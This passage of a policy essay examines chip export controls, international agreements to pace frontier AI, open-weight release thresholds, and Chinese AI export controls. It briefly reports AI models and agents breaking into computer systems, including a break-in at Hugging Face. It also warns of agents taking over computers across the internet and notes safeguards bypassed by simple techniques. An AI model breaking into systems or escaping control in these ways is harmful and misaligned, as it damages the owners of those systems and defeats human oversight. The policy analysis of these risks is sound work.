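Much of the paper's evidence that restrictions lead people to hide their activity comes from chip controls. It cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Smuggling on this scale weakens the case for any policy that depends on hardware, including the one Gomes prefers. Built-in checks would make smuggled chips less useful only if manufacturers adopted them and buyers couldn't switch to chips without them.

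### A longer lag and its price

Chip controls can delay the next, more capable open model and limit how many people a developer can serve. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, linked Moonshot's suspension of new K3 subscriptions to a shortage of computing power as well as high demand. Chip controls can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. They also won't stop someone who wants a few hundred answers about a virus, because a server that can run K3 costs about $58 an hour.

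The chip shortage is also one reason Chinese companies publish weights, so tighter controls could limit the models they can build while giving them more reason to release them openly. A government mainly concerned about open models can't assume that limiting a developer's chips will also make the developer more cautious.

The controls also encourage China to build its own supply. Huawei already supports running K3.1 Pro on its chips, and Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead. If Chinese manufacturers catch up, the United States will lose both the sales and the influence it now has through its position in the supply chain. Amodei's restriction on chipmaking equipment is meant to delay that, but it needs the cooperation of the other countries that make the equipment.

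The controls also burden countries outside the rivalry. Data centre operators in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and honest buyers in Malaysia or Brazil now have to apply for licences because of what others might do with the chips. Gomes cites 2024 research that found public cloud facilities with AI chips in only 30 countries. Governments elsewhere depend on foreign suppliers, and a small open model may be the only capable system they can run and adapt themselves.

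Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over computing could concentrate power in a few governments and companies, and that monitoring could expose commercial secrets. They recommend legal safeguards and regular reviews of which chips the rules cover. Reviews are especially important if efficiency keeps improving, because a government would then have to lower its computing limits year after year to keep a given ability out of reach, until the limits covered ordinary businesses and eventually personal computers. A government that wants only to delay the most capable models can control just the largest clusters, but it has to use the delay to prepare for the wider release of those models.

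## Coordinated norms and international agreement

Chip controls can slow a developer that does not want to cooperate. An agreement requires cooperation, but it addresses the argument more directly, because the argument starts from the fact that each company and country acts alone. If everyone able to train a frontier model accepted the same limits, a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one, and no rival would publish a dangerous model that the careful company had withheld.

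### What an agreement needs

Such an agreement is realistic only if few parties have to join and they want some of the same things. Each party must also be able to check what the others are doing, and must stand to lose more than it gains by breaking the rules.

An agreement would involve fairly few parties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. The Center for a New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong open-weight models. Suppose these thirteen companies signed an agreement, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping it for a year. The chance that all of them kept it would be only 51 per cent. If two equally reliable governments signed instead, and could make their own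 companies obey, the chance would be 90 per cent.

How easily outsiders can check compliance depends on what the agreement limits. Training takes place inside private data centres, so checking a limit on the pace of development requires inspectors or chips that keep records. A limit on publishing is much easier to check, because developers publish weights for people to find. But nobody can recall weights once they are published, so the penalty has to deter the first violation. If a company expected to earn a billion dollars from a forbidden release and saw a 50 per cent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed two billion dollars.

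| | Limit on the pace of development | Limit on publishing dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Everyone with enough chips to train at the frontier | Everyone with a model above the danger threshold, a group that grows as training gets cheaper |
| Shared interest | Avoiding loss of control, though a slowdown suits the leader best | Avoiding attacks by criminals and terrorists, though open developers lose business |
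| How to check | Inspectors, or records kept by the chips | Anyone can see a release, but only once it is too late |
| After a violation | The developer can still stop training | Copies remain in circulation |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The best-known recent call for coordination came from AI companies' own employees, who released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories want the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They are not asking for a slowdown now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they also want Washington to back an international framework, and they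 acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone.

The signatories therefore accept the premise about competition that critics cite as a reason to give up, but they treat it as a reason for governments to act.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) says that all the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines. According to Willison (2026), the statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

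Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, and Amodei and several other co-founders signed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes its explanation that society needs time to prepare for AI that improves itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development. Google and Meta employees signed too, but their signatures don't commit the companies to anything.

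The statement also won some support in Congress. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) cites break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models that summer and calls for mandatory rules.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the statement's claims in two guest posts. The second, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written with colleagues, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but finds other parts of the case less clear. A government can act on the statement without settling that disagreement, because tools for slowing development would be worth having even if it never used them.

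### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the slowdown should begin immediately. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

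He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm this. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

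1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

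Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In November, Amodei wrote that its evaluators had started work, and he called for a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. The second step needs government help because competitors would find it legally difficult to make some of the agreements he has in mind by themselves.

The White House accord, signed on 29 September, is a partial step toward coordination. It brings together the right American companies, which promised internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight. But the accord sets no legal penalty for breaking these promises, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up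 its message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He also points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

This matters most for the third step. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do their safety work without giving up the American lead. That may reassure the US government, but it gives the Chinese government a reason to refuse. Leavy (2026), by contrast, calls the plan "a gift to China". He could be right if only American companies slowed down, so the order of the steps is less flexible in practice than Amodei suggests.

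### Whether pacing would cover open models

Both proposals are about how fast developers build more capable models. The employees' request, as Nolan and Axios report it, concerns the speed of development, and none of Amodei's three steps, as he summarises them, sets a rule for publishing weights. An American company that published frontier models would fall under the first two. Moonshot and Z.ai would fall under the third, which is the hardest to achieve. (Amodei had asked in July for compulsory testing of open and closed models alike, so the September plan is only part of what he wants.)

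Slowing the development of closed models could even shorten the time defenders have to prepare. If closed models are four months ahead and their developers slow to half speed while open developers continue as before, the lead would disappear after eight months.

mtslive, in *America First*, raises the possibility that open developers would slow down as well. People who want a treaty often say that China would otherwise overtake the United States. Yet some of the same people say that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slowing American models might slow everyone, with no treaty at all.

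The evidence is mixed on how much Chinese developers depend on American companies. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had made distillation harder, but Moonshot's own training made K3.1 Pro much better at building exploits than K3. A slowdown in America would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, though not enough to make their agreement unnecessary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, proposes a full agreement between the two countries. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues as it is. His deal would prohibit rapid, automated self-improvement, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Data centres that train frontier models would have to publish their designs, training methods and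 safety techniques, while those that serve customers could stay private.

Such openness would make cheating harder to hide and let everyone use the best safety research. It would also give the same methods to developers outside the deal. Kokotajlo's plan therefore depends heavily on keeping large numbers of chips away from anyone who has not signed.

### A threshold for publishing weights

A norm for open releases would have to define which models are too dangerous to publish. The fullest attempt to do this is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai. The framework is unusual because Z.ai publishes some of the world's strongest open models. It covers only open models whose dangerous abilities are at or near the frontier.

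The paper argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can no longer filter requests or ban users. The developer should therefore judge the model by the most dangerous version a well-funded attacker could produce by retraining it, and give auditors full access to the weights before release.

The result puts a model in one of three zones:

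| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone has removed the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Releases in stages, vets those who may download the model, or offers it only as a service while it considers publishing |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

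The boundary depends partly on society's defences. The same model could be too dangerous to publish while hospitals run unpatched software, and acceptable a year later once the software is patched. This gives governments a reason to improve defences, but it is awkward for open weights, which reach well-protected and badly protected countries on the same day. The framework also relies on an overall judgement of risk instead of a separate test for each factor, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and an international agreement would need a firmer standard.

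Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of caution in practice. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. That gave the partners a head start. But a release that follows a careful procedure can still give attackers a powerful tool. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working Firefox exploits, and simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests.

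The framework has two other weaknesses as a basis for agreement. It recommends the heaviest testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well behind it, so the standard could loosen every time closed models improve. The authors acknowledge this risk and tell developers to review the cumulative trend. The framework also leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Amodei's plan is mainly about loss of control, so the two proposals would have to be combined to cover both kinds of harm.

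Some open developers have already exercised restraint. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a fixed limit before publishing it, and Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's later training. But Moonshot promised only to avoid increasing hacking ability beyond what already existed, which is much weaker than a promise to withhold any model above a certain level of danger. The framework goes further by recommending that developers suspend such releases, but the recommendation does not bind Z.ai or anyone else.

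### China's open door and its new controls

An agreement on open models would achieve little without China. In a speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI and described the moment as a "rare, historic opportunity", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). He also warned about the pace of AI's advance.

The Chinese government was already considering limits. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters had reported nine days earlier that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release.

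Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a tiered system that China seems to be moving toward. Developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. They see Beijing's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders say leaves the country about two years behind. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers models to design chips for. Beijing's support could therefore weaken if the shortage eased, or if a model became too valuable to give away.

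On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. Anything already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the leading models as a main target.

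The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict those for discovering vulnerabilities. China and the United States seem to share an interest in preventing such misuse, because malware written by an open Chinese model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones.

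The draft also serves China's rivalry with Washington, and a restriction meant to keep technology from competitors can disappear when the competition changes. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, who stresses that export control usually does not mean an export ban. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models.

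So far the shift is mostly potential. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers had predicted a closure since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, yet releases continued. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the public consultation on the export controls was still open. The clearest signs of restraint by the companies themselves are delays, such as Z.ai's staged release and Moonshot's practice of selling access before publishing the weights.

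If China did keep its best models at home, the effect would be considerable, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was much further behind the frontier at its release than K3.1 Pro was. Foreigners could still use the Chinese models as a service, but only under the developers' control. American developers of open models might catch up before long, and the Chinese controls would not stop them from publishing.

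### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington on 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay made a slowdown central to the American debate. As the summit began, Hedlin complained that the question of what to do about open models had received surprisingly little attention.

The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The channel could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid and each government needed to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. But neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what a developer may build or publish. They are a place to negotiate such limits, and Amodei welcomed them as such.

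Chinese developers badly want American chips, so in such a negotiation Washington could in principle offer to relax its export controls in return for inspections or a promise to withhold the most dangerous models. Amodei opposes that trade and wants to coordinate on safety while keeping the controls. Anthropic argues that an American lead of 12 to 24 months would help its efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A comfortable lead might well make Washington more willing to slow down, but it could also make Beijing more determined to catch up, and China would have little to gain from an agreement that kept it behind.

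### Bank supervisors and nuclear weapons

Amodei models embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, whom regulators sometimes place inside a bank to work alongside its staff. The comparison holds for access, since a supervisor who is there every day sees far more than one who reads a report every few months. But evaluators who depend on a company's voluntary promise lack a bank supervisor's legal power. A bank that defies its regulator can lose the right to do business.

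Authorities can seize a failing bank, and a company can switch off a closed model if evaluators discover a fault in it. After an open release, no one can recall the copies that others have downloaded. Evaluators of open models would therefore have to finish their work before publication and have the power to postpone the release.

The other precedent is the two governments' own agreement to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. It shows that rivals can accept a common rule about AI when each fears the same disaster. However, that rule was unusually easy to accept, because neither side wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither gives up a product or an export market by agreeing. The rule also binds governments, which alone control the weapons it covers. An agreement on open models would bind private companies, which would lose customers, and would cover something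 that a single employee could copy onto a few disks.

### When one developer refuses

One objection to such agreements is that a single defector can defeat them. If twelve developers comply and a thirteenth publishes a dangerous model, attackers can use that model.

The usual reply is that very few actors have the resources to defect at the frontier. A group of hobbyists cannot train a frontier model in secret. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at ten times China's, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* says that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. Any likely defector would be a well-known company that needs chips, electricity and customers, and governments can threaten its access to all three.

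This reply works well for a limit on the pace of development. A defector with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would take roughly one to two years to catch up even if the leaders stopped advancing, under the same assumptions about better algorithms as in the earlier calculation for chip controls. That is about as long as the slowdown Amodei wants. Both calculations leave out distillation, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

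The reply gets weaker every year when applied to a limit on publishing because, as Toner notes, any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. If a dangerous model costs $500 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds a year, it will cost about $19 million in three years. By then hundreds of companies and universities could afford to train one, and an agreement among thirteen developers would no longer cover most of those who could publish one.

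An agreement would also come too late for abilities that open models already have, such as building browser exploits, but it could still matter for abilities that only closed models have today. If open models reach that level during 2027, as British officials expect, governments that want a rule in place first have about a year to agree on it.
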